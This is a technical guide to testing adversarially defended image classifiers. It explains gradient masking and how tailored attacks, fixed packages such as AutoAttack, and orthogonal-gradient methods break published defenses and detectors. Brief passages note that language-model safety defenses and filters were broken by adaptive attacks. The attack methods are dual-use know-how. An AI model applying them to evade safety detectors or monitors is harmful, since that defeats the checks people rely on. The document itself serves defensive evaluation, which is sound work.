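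$$\hat g(x) = \frac{1}{n\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{L(x+\delta_j)-L(x-\delta_j)}{2}\,\delta_j$$

The typical size of the random changes, σ, was 8/255, the same as the permitted perturbation. Averaging over 20,000 altered images per step largely removed the jumps and left the underlying trend. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0 percent for the ordinary network and 0.16 percent for the adversarially trained one. The attack runs the network about two million times per image, which is a lot of computation but feasible for a small classifier.

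Xiao and colleagues treated transfer from a separately trained copy as the strongest black-box attack, though it is often weak in practice. They ran no attack that searched by querying the defended model. Croce and Hein ran one called Square Attack, which makes random changes to an image and uses only the model's scores. On another adversarially trained version of the defense, it cut accuracy from a reported 52.4 percent to 20.44 percent. With more queries and restarts, accuracy fell to 8.0 percent on a sample of 500 images. An attacker who knew nothing about *k*-winners-take-all could therefore have defeated most of its protection.

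### A center loss in place of softmax cross-entropy

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, changed the loss used in training. Before training, they fix one point, or center, for each class in the space of the network's internal features, with the centers spread as far apart as possible. The network then learns to place each image near the center of its class. With *z* for the image's features and μ<sub>y</sub> for the correct center, the loss is

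$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|z-\mu_y\|^2$$

The model predicts the class whose center is nearest. Pang and colleagues expected packing the images of each class closely together to make the model more robust. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, they reported 24.8 percent accuracy under 50-step PGD, compared with 3.6 percent for a network trained with the usual loss.

Tramèr and colleagues first looked at the class scores. The highest was typically near 0 and the rest near −200. The gap is this large because the ten centers, each at a distance of 10 from the origin and spread as far apart as possible, lie about 14.9 from each other, and the square of that is 222. Such gaps make the cross-entropy gradient vanish, as in defensive distillation. Dividing the scores by a constant had broken distillation, but here it lowered accuracy only from 24 to 18 percent.

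They then dropped cross-entropy and, for each wrong class *t*, minimized the squared distance from the image's features to that class's center, ‖*z* − μ<sub>t</sub>‖². This objective is consistent, since a distance of zero puts the features exactly on the wrong center. Accuracy fell below 0.5 percent at nearly the same ε.

Tramèr and colleagues say the original test used cross-entropy and included no adaptive attack, but Pang and colleagues describe two adaptive objectives in that test, one that pushes the features away from the correct center and one that pulls them toward a chosen wrong center.

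Pushing the features away from the correct center is not a consistent objective. If they move from μ<sub>y</sub> to 3μ<sub>y</sub>, their distance from that center grows from 0 to 20, but the other centers are now about 33 away, so the answer stays the same. But pulling the features toward a wrong center is the same objective that later broke the defense, apart from a factor of ½ that makes no difference to PGD, which uses only the sign of the gradient. Yet Pang and colleagues reported 26.6 percent accuracy under that attack. Trying every wrong class in turn may explain part of the gap, or the code may not have matched the description. Either way, someone who read only the description would have had little reason to doubt the test.

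### Whether one attack could have broken them all

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no single strategy would have been enough for all thirteen defenses. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a fixed package of four attacks, on four of these defenses, which provides a partial check of that conclusion.

| Defense | Accuracy reported by developers | After the fixed package | After the tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|
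| *k*-winners-take-all, adversarially trained | 52.4% | 18.5% | 0.16% |
| Center loss | 31.4% | 0% | Under 0.5% |
| Ensemble trained for diversity | 30.4% | 0% | 0% |
| ME-Net (random pixel removal and rebuilding) | 40.8% | 18.2% | 15% |
| ME-Net, adversarially trained | 52.8% | 26.3% | 32% |

*The first two columns of figures come from Croce and Hein, the last from Tramèr and colleagues. The two groups sometimes used different networks, and for the ensemble different values of ε, so small differences mean little.*

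The package did about as well as the tailored attacks on three of the four defenses, and better on one version of ME-Net. It needed a variety of attacks to do this. On the center-loss model, its cross-entropy attack alone left accuracy at 89.48 percent, while a second attack, whose loss ignores the scale of the scores, reduced it to zero. The package did worse on *k*-winners-take-all, where it left an apparent robustness of 18.5 percent and a tailored attack left almost none. It also can't be applied directly to several of the other nine defenses, such as those that reject suspicious inputs.

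The conclusion therefore holds, though it understates how well a good fixed package does. Later results weaken the group's further claim that nobody can automate the work. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a search program that beat the package on 10 models, and Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, got language-model agents to defeat as many as 21 percent of a set of real defenses.

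Tramèr and colleagues point out that, for any given attack, someone can build a defense that stops the attack without being robust. Xiao and colleagues, for example, knew about BPDA and designed a network on which they expected it to fail.

### What a vendor's claim is worth

A vendor's statement that it ran adaptive attacks is weak evidence that its defense is robust, because the developers of several broken defenses could truthfully have said the same.

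An attack is adaptive only relative to a particular defense. Averaging over random draws (EOT) is adaptive against random resizing, but against a defense with no randomness it is a fixed attack. For example, *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* uses two adaptive attacks, both taken from earlier papers, and one of them is averaging. The paper explains that averaging reduces random variation but doesn't remove a consistent bias like the one its defense introduces, so the defense's success against averaging was to be expected.

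*ATAC* (2025), which proposes a defense for the image-and-text model CLIP, gives a buyer more information. It describes two attacks designed specifically for this defense, with access to every component and setting. One attack deliberately triggers the defense's correction step while raising the loss of the whole system. A reader can see which part of the defense each attack exploits and judge whether a better target exists. However, the defense's own developers designed both attacks, so the test was not independent.

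Adaptive evaluation has not improved everywhere since 2020. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports fully or substantially breaking 12 well-known language-model defenses, and concludes that adaptive evaluation in that field is worse than it was for image classifiers a decade earlier.

### The case for standard attacks

The main objection to tailored attacks is that they are hard to compare and repeat. If a skilled team attacks one product and a weaker team attacks another, the second may look safer only because its testers were less skilled. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, call tailored attacks time-consuming and say that methods such as BPDA "can hardly be standardized". An earlier ranking relied entirely on attacks submitted by outsiders and received too few to remain useful. RobustBench instead runs AutoAttack on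 every model, independently of the developers. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks.

These are good reasons to run a fixed package first, especially when a buyer is comparing bids, but weaker reasons to stop there. Finding a tailored attack takes skill and luck, but checking one doesn't, because the tester can hand over the altered images and the code, and anyone with the model can run them again. Tramèr and colleagues published their code and offered developers the images for this purpose. The tester's skill remains a serious concern when a tailored attack fails.

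RobustBench doesn't rely on the package alone. It flags results that may be unreliable, invites tailored attacks from outsiders, and lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found alongside the standard score. It also excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models with random components, and models that run an optimization while classifying, because no standard test works reliably on them. An acceptance tester has to test whatever defense the vendor delivers, unless the contract excludes such models.

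## How to tell whether the test attack was strong enough

When a model stays accurate under attack, the tester should check the attack before crediting the defense. The simplest checks compare two attacks, one of which should logically be stronger. An attack with more steps, more knowledge or more room to change the input should do at least as well as one with less. If the stronger attack does worse, its search has gone wrong.

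### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients, and the checklist by Carlini and colleagues covers all five.

One sign that the test attack was too weak is that a single-step attack such as FGSM fools more images than a many-step attack such as PGD. PGD can reach every point that FGSM can, so it should fool at least as many. If it doesn't, it has probably got stuck where no small step raises the loss, although a larger one would. Plotting the loss after each step for a few images usually shows whether this has happened.

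Another sign of a weak attack is that a black-box attack beats a white-box one, since the white-box attacker knows everything the black-box attacker knows and has the gradient as well. On the center-loss network, accuracy was 89.48 percent under a PGD attack on cross-entropy, but Croce and Hein measured only 35.82 percent under the black-box Square Attack. From those two results alone, a tester would know that the PGD figure was far too high.

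The size of the gap matters, though. On all nine digit classifiers that Croce and Hein tested, Square Attack did at least as well as every gradient attack. On one of these, a PGD-trained network from Mądry and colleagues, accuracy was 88.56 percent under Square Attack and 90.57 percent under PGD, so PGD had missed some adversarial examples, but not many.

Random search also shouldn't find anything that a gradient attack missed, because it is about the weakest attack possible. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the limit. Carlini and colleagues suggest starting far from the original image, moving closer after each success, and repeating this for about a hundred images with a few hundred thousand samples each. This takes tens of millions of model runs, which is practical for a small classifier but not for a large one.

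Raising ε, the limit on how much an attack may change an image, should raise the attack's success rate. Every image within ε = 0.03 of the original is also within 0.06, so any change that worked at the smaller limit is still allowed at the larger one. At ε = 0.5, the attacker can turn any image solid gray, so no classifier can do better than guessing. With ten equally common classes, any reported accuracy above 10 percent at that limit comes from a weak attack.

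Finally, an attack with no limit on how much it can change the image should succeed every time, because the attacker could swap in a picture of something else. The toy model of distillation fails this check, because PGD stays at its starting point however large the limit is.

Carlini and colleagues also suggest checking whether the attack ran for long enough by doubling the number of steps and seeing if the success rate rises. A hundred or a thousand steps are usually enough for small changes to photographs, but the researchers mention cases that needed a million.

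An attack can be weak without showing any of these signs. For instance, randomized models tend to defeat both black-box attacks and simple gradient attacks, so a comparison of the two may look normal even though both are failing.

### Overestimated robustness after TRADES training

The black-box comparison exposed a problem in TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained the same network repeatedly, changing only the random seed. Only some runs produced masked gradients. The table compares a run with masked gradients to one without, both on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

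| Accuracy | Regular run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 53.63% | 55.93% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 24.41% | 28.72% |
| Square Attack | 24.26% | 12.15% |
| AutoAttack | 20.27% | 10.42% |

A buyer who compared these two models on unaltered images and under PGD would choose the unstable one, which is about half as robust under AutoAttack.

How often this happened depended on the training settings. Li and colleagues trained ten networks at each setting and counted a run as unstable if accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. With a low weight on resisting attacks (β = 1), every run was unstable. With β = 3, all ten runs were unstable when the network trained on 128 images at a time, seven were unstable with 256, and none were with 512. With β = 6, no setting produced more than one unstable run in ten. A vendor could therefore retrain a sound model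 with the same settings and deliver a masked one.

Li and colleagues trace the problem to the TRADES loss, which compares the model's output on an altered image with its output on the original instead of with the correct label. The network seems to overfit to the attack used in training. To detect this, they use a measure called the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), which for an attack that has reached the point *x<sup>k</sup>* is

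$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; (x+\delta-x^{k})^{\top}\, \nabla_x L(x^{k})$$

This formula estimates how much further the loss would rise if the attack moved to the best permitted point and the gradient stayed the same along the way. A value near zero suggests the attack has converged. In the unstable runs, the value jumped during training, and Li and colleagues propose adding random noise to the training images when the value jumps. However, the formula gives zero whenever the gradient is zero, so it would not detect the masking in a distilled network.

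### Indicators of attack failure

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) turns this kind of debugging into a partly automated procedure with six indicators, each with its own remedy.

| Indicator | What triggers it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it returns an error | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by 10% or more on average at 100 random points very close to the image | Averaging (EOT) |
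| Silent success | The attack passed through an adversarial example but returned a later point that fails | Return the best point found |
| Incomplete optimization | The last ten steps contributed 1% or more of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The result fools the stand-in model used for the attack but not the real one | Attack the whole defense |
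| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | A different loss |

The tester checks the first two indicators on about ten images before running the full attack, because a useless gradient would waste the run. The tester checks the next three after the attack. If none of them triggers and the attack still fails, the tester reruns it without a limit.

Silent success is a programming error in which the attack finds an adversarial example and then moves away from it. Pintor and colleagues found this error in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python attack libraries. In the original test of *k*-winners-take-all, it happened on 23 percent of the images.

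They applied the procedure to seven published defenses, using 100 images for each. At least one indicator triggered for every original evaluation. The defenses' accuracy was between 32 and 95 percent under the original attacks and between 0 and 9 percent under the repaired ones. No indicator triggered for two networks whose evaluations were already sound, one undefended and one with standard adversarial training.

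The 9 percent was for *k*-winners-take-all, where two indicators were still active after the repairs. They were a useful warning that the attack was still too weak, since Tramèr and colleagues had cut accuracy to almost zero by averaging across ten times as many altered images.

The unlimited-attack indicator is harder to interpret. It triggered for all six newer models that Pintor and colleagues examined, and they concluded that the robustness evaluations of all six were unreliable. Croce and Hein's results for two of those models suggest that the effect on measured accuracy varies. Going from a single cross-entropy attack to their full package lowered accuracy from 61.74 to 59.53 percent for one model and from 50.12 to 41.44 percent for the other. When the indicator triggers, a tester has reason to try another loss but can't tell from the indicator how much accuracy will fall.

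### Planting an adversarial example

A more direct check is to give the attack a problem that definitely has a solution. Carlini and colleagues had suggested trying new attacks on deliberately broken models. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, worked out how to build such a model from the defense under test. For each test image, the procedure is as follows:

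1. Make many slightly altered copies that stay well inside the limit ε, and one or more copies exactly at the limit.
2. Run all of them through the defended network up to its last layer, and record the internal features.
3. Train a new last layer with only two classes, "inside" and "at the limit", until it separates the two groups perfectly. Skip the image if this is impossible.
4. Scale the new layer so that its scores cover the same range as the original's.
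5. Run the original attack on the modified network, starting from the unaltered image.
6. Try about as many random points as the attack used queries, for comparison.

The unaltered image belongs to the "inside" class, so every copy at the limit is an adversarial example. The rest of the network is unchanged, including whatever masks the gradient. Step 4 matters because very large scores can mask the gradient, and a new layer with small scores would hide the problem.

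Zimmermann and colleagues require the attack to succeed on at least 95 percent of images. If random points succeed nearly as often as the attack, the test was too easy, and passing it is only weak evidence that the attack is strong.

The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defenses failed the test. Nobody had yet broken two of those 11 defenses. For one of the two, the attack found the planted example only 4 percent of the time, which led the researchers to a bug. A component that should have stayed fixed during testing was still adjusting itself to the images. They fixed this and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The attack then passed the test perfectly, and the defense's accuracy fell from a reported 60.15 percent to 1 percent or less.

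The other unbroken defense used a detector to reject suspicious inputs, and the original attack had not accounted for the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues test such defenses twice. In the first test, the attack must find a planted example that the detector accepts, and in the second, one that the detector rejects. The original attack succeeded 26 percent of the time in the first test and 63 percent in the second. A new attack on both the classifier and the detector succeeded 99 percent of the time and cut the defense's accuracy from 99 percent to below 12 percent.

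Two flawed evaluations passed the planted test. In one, the attack code was sound, but its users gave it the model's own answers instead of the correct labels, so the attack sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The planted test cannot catch this error because the modified network always starts with the right answer. In the other, random guessing succeeded more than 75 percent of the time, and the researchers could not make the test harder.

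Conversely, four of the improved attacks failed the test even though they had broken their defenses. Failing the test therefore means a better attack probably exists, and the defense may or may not be robust.

This test works with any kind of attack, while Pintor and colleagues' indicators work only with attacks that follow gradients. But the tester has to retrain part of the model, which is impossible if the vendor supplies only a sealed product. Defenses with an unusual last stage also need their own version of the test.

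### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack, the fixed package from Croce and Hein, avoids some common failures by choosing its own settings. It runs four attacks in turn, each only on the images that survived the earlier ones:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss;
- Auto-PGD with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores, aimed at up to nine wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer;
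- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries per image.

Auto-PGD begins with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set intervals. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and goes back to the best point so far. Its second loss, the difference of logits ratio, is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

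Here *z<sub>y</sub>* is the correct class's score, and *z*<sub>(1)</sub> and *z*<sub>(3)</sub> are the largest and third-largest scores. For scores of 5, 3 and 1, with the first class correct, the loss is −2/4, or −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 gives −200/400, which is still −0.5, so the scaling that made distillation look robust has no effect on this loss.

The variety matters because most of the attacks fail badly on some model. Across 49 models, the cross-entropy attack at its worst left the model's accuracy 89 points higher than the best attack in the package did. The largest gap was 70 points for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and less than 12 for the DLR attack.

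AutoAttack became the usual way to measure robustness because it needs no tuning. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the current standard tool of RobustBench, which *VanillaBench* (2026) calls the most widely used standardized benchmark of adversarial robustness.

The software warns users about the kinds of models that RobustBench excludes, such as those with zero gradients or random components. It also warns them when Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the gradient attacks' result. Croce and colleagues added this rule because of *k*-winners-take-all. AutoAttack left that defense with 18.50 percent accuracy, but restarting Square Attack 30 times lowered it to 7.40 percent, and the tailored attack by Tramèr and colleagues lowered it to almost zero.

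AutoAttack's scores for models with ordinary adversarial training have been much harder to lower. The three leading models on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 list in 2021 had AutoAttack scores between 64 and 67 percent, and the lowest scores known from other evaluations were at most 0.06 percentage points lower. A buyer can therefore trust the AutoAttack score of a plain adversarially trained classifier more than that of a model with an unusual design or extra components.

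*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) argues that obfuscated gradients are unlikely to have inflated its AutoAttack results, because AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients. Including such an attack is not enough to support that conclusion, as *k*-winners-take-all shows, but the conclusion may well be right because the method is a form of adversarial training.

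### Automated testing in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have recently tried to automate more of the checking. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) uses a benchmark called AttackBench, which gives every gradient attack the same number of queries and ranks it by how close it comes to the best result from all the attacks combined. This helps a tester pick a good attack, but the ranking cannot reveal a weakness that all the attacks miss. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) studies how rounding errors in the gradient of cross-entropy can also make a model seem more robust than it is.

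*Auto-ART* presents a test suite with more than 50 attacks and a quick check for masking that runs before them. Its developer reports that the check detects masking in 92 percent of cases. That figure deserves caution because it is based on only 12 known cases, and the developer chose the main threshold to reach that rate on them.

The main signal is also questionable. *Auto-ART* calls it FOSC, but computes it as the average size of the gradient and treats a large value as a sign of masking, so a distilled network with zero gradients would pass. Its flag on one RobustBench model looks like a false alarm, because Croce and Hein's gradient attacks had worked normally on that model, leaving 43 to 46 percent accuracy against 53 percent for the gradient-free Square Attack. The suite also compares attacks with and without gradients, which is probably the more useful part of the check.

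*Auto-ART* also includes a second measure, which predicts robustness without running an attack. It uses how tightly the model groups each class's features and how far apart the groups are. On ten RobustBench models, its ranking agreed well with AutoAttack's and took about a thirtieth of the computing time. The center-loss network would probably score well because it was designed to have tight, widely spaced groups, but a tailored attack reduced its accuracy to almost nothing. The measure may therefore help rank similar models, but it is a poor basis for accepting a new kind of defense.

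For language-model agents that build tailored attacks, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini and colleagues) recommends reporting the result on every defense, because an average can hide which ones the agent broke. The paper's success rates date from early 2025 and probably understate what current agents can do.

### What a passed check leaves open

These checks can expose an inadequate test, but a test that passes them all may still be inadequate. Two attacks may miss the same adversarial examples, in which case comparing them won't reveal the failure. An attack may also find a planted example but miss the natural ones, which can lie in parts of the input space that are harder to search. Pintor and colleagues compare their indicators to software testing, which finds known kinds of bugs without proving that a program has none. Carlini and colleagues call the items on their checklist "neither necessary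 nor sufficient" and expect that some completely ineffective defenses would satisfy every one.

A mathematical proof of a model's minimum accuracy, where one exists, shows how much further a stronger attack could lower the test result. One of the digit classifiers that Croce and Hein tested had a proof that its accuracy on the test images could not fall below 93.32 percent at ε = 0.3. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96 percent, so no attack within that ε limit could lower the result by more than 0.64 percentage points. For most large models, such proofs require too much computation.

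## Defenses that detect and reject attack inputs

Some defenses leave the classifier vulnerable to adversarial examples and try to catch those inputs before anyone acts on its output. Fixed attack packages such as AutoAttack can't test these defenses directly, so the tester usually has to build an attack.

### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

A detector gives each input a score *s*(*x*) for how suspicious it looks, and the system rejects the input if the score is above a threshold τ. The score may come from a second neural network, for example, or from how much the classifier's answer changes when the detector adds noise to the input.

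The developer can set the threshold using normal inputs alone. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) first choose a false-alarm rate α, the share of normal inputs the system may wrongly reject. They then score *n* normal inputs not used to build the detector, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and use the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. With 999 inputs and α = 5 percent, that is the 950th score. About 5 percent of later normal inputs will then cause false alarms, provided they resemble the inputs used to set the threshold. If they differ, as when a detector calibrated on desert images is used in snow, the false-alarm rate may be much higher.

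A lower threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more normal inputs, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) suggest reporting at least the detection rate at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. Even at that rate, a camera that takes 10,000 pictures a day would raise 100 false alarms daily.

The consequences of a rejection depend on what the system does next. It may ask for another image or send the input to an analyst, which takes a little time. But Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) point out in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* that a self-driving car that rejects an altered speed-limit sign may be unable to determine how to react.

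### Why adding the two losses can fail

An attacker who knows about the detector wants a change δ that meets three conditions:

$$\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon, \qquad f(x+\delta)=t, \qquad s(x+\delta)\le\tau$$

Here *t* is a wrong class. PGD keeps the change within ε by projection, but it can follow only one quantity at a time. The obvious solution is to add the two remaining goals together and minimize

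$$L_t(x+\delta)+\lambda\, s(x+\delta)$$

where *L<sub>t</sub>* is low when the model outputs *t*, and λ is the weight on evading the detector.

To see how this can go wrong, suppose the search can reach three altered images. The classifier gap is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of class *t*, so it is negative when the classifier chooses *t*, as the attacker intends. The detector gap is *s* − τ, which is negative when the system accepts the image.

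| Image | Classifier gap | Detector gap | Sum, λ = 0.1 | Sum, λ = 1 | Sum, λ = 10 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −5 | 0.5 | −4 | −49 | Accepted, but not as class *t* |
| B | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.11 | −0.2 | −1.1 | Attack succeeds |
| C | −5 | 1 | −4.9 | −4 | 5 | Classified as *t*, but rejected |

Only B is a successful attack, but no λ gives it the lowest sum. Its sum is lower than A's only when λ is below about 0.22, and lower than C's only when λ is above about 4.5. A tester who tried every λ would therefore still conclude that the detector had worked.

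Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, call this problem perturbation waste. The attack uses up its permitted change on a goal it has already met. Even where a suitable weight exists, the weight that works at the start of the search may not work at the end.

One remedy is to stop rewarding progress on a goal once it is met. If every negative gap in the table counts as zero, B has a sum of 0, which is lower than the sum for A or C at any positive weight. Carlini and Wagner used this kind of cutoff against one detector. It doesn't help when the two goals require opposite changes to the image.

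### Selective and orthogonal gradient steps

The selective method of Bryniarski and colleagues avoids the sum by checking the classifier's answer before each step. If the answer is not yet *t*, the step lowers the classifier's loss. Otherwise, it lowers the detector's score.

The two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions, so each step may undo the one before. The orthogonal method therefore removes the part of each step that would affect the other goal. Let *a* be the direction that lowers the current goal's loss fastest, and *b* the same for the other goal. The attack moves along

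$$u = a-\frac{a\cdot b}{b\cdot b}\,b$$

Suppose an image has two pixels, with *a* = (3, 1) for the classifier and *b* = (−1, 1) for the detector. Then *a*·*b* = −2, so a step along *a* would raise the detector's score. Since *b*·*b* = 2, the formula gives *u* = (3, 1) + (−1, 1) = (2, 2). This direction is perpendicular to *b*, so a small step along it lowers the classifier's loss while leaving the detector's score almost unchanged. If *a* and *b* were exactly opposite, *u* would be zero, but that is unlikely in an image with thousands of pixels.

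Bryniarski and colleagues tried the orthogonal method on four previously unbroken detectors. They tried the selective method on three of them, leaving out the one based on steganalysis because it was slow to run. The table gives the share of attacks that produced the chosen wrong class and got past the detector, with ε = 0.01 and a false alarm rate of 5 percent.

| Detector | Developers' result | Selective | Orthogonal |
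|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot (plants decoy weaknesses in the classifier and watches for attacks that use them) | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Dense-layer analysis (a second network reads the classifier's internal activity) | At most 13% | 83% | 37.4% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency (compares the answers of two related classifiers) | At most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% |
| Steganalysis (looks for disturbed relations between neighboring pixels) | 3% | – | 98.8% |

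At ε = 0.031, the orthogonal method succeeded every time against all four detectors. At the smaller limit, it did much worse than the selective method against dense-layer analysis, so a tester should run both. The steganalysis result is weaker evidence than the others because the attackers rebuilt that detector themselves and replaced its final stage with a small neural network.

### What earlier detectors recognized

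Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six did much worse than their developers believed, even against attackers who did not know about the detector and used a stronger standard attack. Against attackers with full knowledge, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data.

Two of the detectors were trained on adversarial examples of handwritten digits, and they caught about 98 percent of new ones when the attacker did not know a detector was in use. Attacks tailored to the detectors evaded both every time, with changes only about 10 percent larger than those needed to fool an undefended model. For one of the detectors, Carlini and Wagner treated "adversarial" as an eleventh class, with a score that exceeded the other ten exactly when the detector would reject the image. They could then use an ordinary attack on this eleven-class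 model to find images that were misclassified and also passed the detector.

The same approach failed against a detector that runs the classifier many times, switching off random neurons, and rejects the image if the answers vary. The detector caught 60 percent of the attacks because its score was on a scale that gradient descent handled badly. Carlini and Wagner then ignored the score and pushed many fixed versions of the network toward the same wrong class, so that their answers would agree. This succeeded 98 percent of the time. On photographs, the changes had to be about five times larger than without the detector, though they were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only detector they had not completely broken. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reported that combining detectors did not solve the problem either.

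Another detector worked on images of digits because their border pixels are almost always black, and standard attacks brightened those pixels slightly. This difference disappeared on photographs.

Detectors can also respond to traits of particular attacks. One detector in the 2020 study by Tramèr and colleagues adds noise to an image and checks whether the class scores shift. Some standard attacks stop just after the model's answer changes, so noise easily changes it back. Others make the model unusually confident, which the test also picks up. The detector's developers reported a 71.4 percent detection rate at ε = 8/255.

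Tramèr and colleagues altered each attacked image until its raw scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The classifier got every altered image wrong, and the detector caught only 17 percent of them. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none, so it flagged attacked images less often than normal ones.

The defense in *GAT* (2019), from the same group of thirteen, remained partly effective under a stronger attack. It uses a separate adversarially trained detector for each class. *GAT* tested it with an attack that tried to raise the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors, although an attacker needs to fool only the detector for the class that the model outputs. Targeting one class at a time lowered robust accuracy from 55 to 37 percent for one version and from 30 to 11 percent for another, at a false alarm rate of 5 percent.

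### Turning a detector into a classifier

A tester can judge how plausible a detection claim is before running any attack. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector robust at distance ε can be used to build a classifier robust at ε/2. A detector is robust at distance ε on an image *x* if the system accepts *x* and labels it correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε.

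The new classifier handles a possibly altered image *x′* as follows:

1. Run the system with its detector. If it accepts *x′*, give its label.
2. If it rejects *x′*, search all images within ε/2 of *x′* for one that the system accepts, and give that image's label. If there is none, guess.

Suppose an attacker has moved *x* by at most ε/2 to get *x′*. The search in step 2 must find an image the system accepts, because *x* itself is accepted and is within ε/2 of *x′*. Any image the search finds is within ε/2 of *x′*, and therefore within ε of *x*. The system rejects any image within that distance that it would mislabel, so the label is correct.

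The search would take far too long to be practical, but the new classifier needs no more training data than the detector did. Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. A claim of 90 percent robust accuracy with detection at ε = 8/255 should therefore be as surprising as a claim of 90 percent for a plain classifier at 4/255. The best classifier on CIFAR-10 at the time reached about 79 percent.

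Tramèr applied this comparison to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier much better than any known. The results reported for one detector worked out to 75 percent robust accuracy at a distance of 2.9, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The best classifier reached 30 percent at half that distance, 1.45. Most of the developers had tested only with fixed attacks.

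The comparison doesn't prove a claim false, since the developers may have made a real breakthrough, or slow searches may provide robustness in a way nobody has yet exploited. A plausible figure also doesn't show that a detector works. The noise-based detector passed the comparison, with an implied 66 percent against 79 percent for the best classifier, even though an adaptive attack had already reduced its detection rate to zero.

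The proof also works in reverse, so a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a slow detector robust at ε. Detection may therefore let a system withstand input changes about twice as large as it could with classification alone, which is a limited gain.

A buyer can halve the vendor's ε and look up the best known robust accuracy at that distance on the same data. If the vendor claims higher accuracy than that, the tester should assume that the vendor's attack was too weak until a stronger attack also fails. No public ranking of robust accuracy exists for military image collections, so the buyer would need to train a robust classifier on the same data for comparison.

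### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Developers now often include attacks designed with knowledge of the detector, as in *GraphRectify* (2026) and *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026). Some of these attacks still have the same weakness as earlier ones. For example, the attack in *USAD* (2026) subtracts the detector's score from the classifier's loss without a weight to balance the two.

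In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked four common types of detector directly, and 97 to 100 percent of the adversarial examples got through. Their defense adds a second network, a verifier, that starts as a copy of the classifier and trains on adversarial examples designed to fool both networks. The system rejects an image if the verifier gives a low probability to the classifier's answer.

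This defense was partly effective. Between 51 and 58 percent of the adversarial examples got through, depending on the dataset and attack, when the false alarm rate was about 5 percent and no pixel changed by more than 8/255. When the attack limited the summed squares of the changes, about 95 percent got through on two datasets and 38 percent on a third. The benefit came from adversarial training, a method that *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) also applies to detectors. In one comparison, leaving it out raised the share that got through from 53.8 to 99.8 percent. Vashagh and Razavi-Far report no test with orthogonal steps, so a better attack may get more examples through.

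Stateful detectors, which look for suspicious patterns across a series of queries, target attackers who can only query the model. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that an adaptive attack succeeded only by adding a lot of noise, and argues that any other adaptive attack would also have to add a lot. One attack is weak evidence for that conclusion. An attacker who prepares the image on a substitute model may also need only one query.

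Results for other kinds of input are mixed. *SpaNN* (2025), which detects adversarial patches, outperformed competing detectors under an attack designed against it. The language-model filter in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) flagged none of the adaptive attacks.

### Scoring a system that can refuse

The basic measure of failure is the number of inputs that the model gets wrong and the detector accepts. The buyer should fix the false-alarm rate before the test and have the vendor set the threshold on separate normal inputs. Otherwise the vendor could lower the threshold after seeing the attacks. A figure averaged over all thresholds cannot replace this measure, because the system will operate at only one threshold.

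The following invented results are for 1,000 inputs and a permitted false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

| Outcome | Unaltered inputs | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack seeking wrong answers | Adaptive attack seeking rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 900 | 130 | 330 | 60 |
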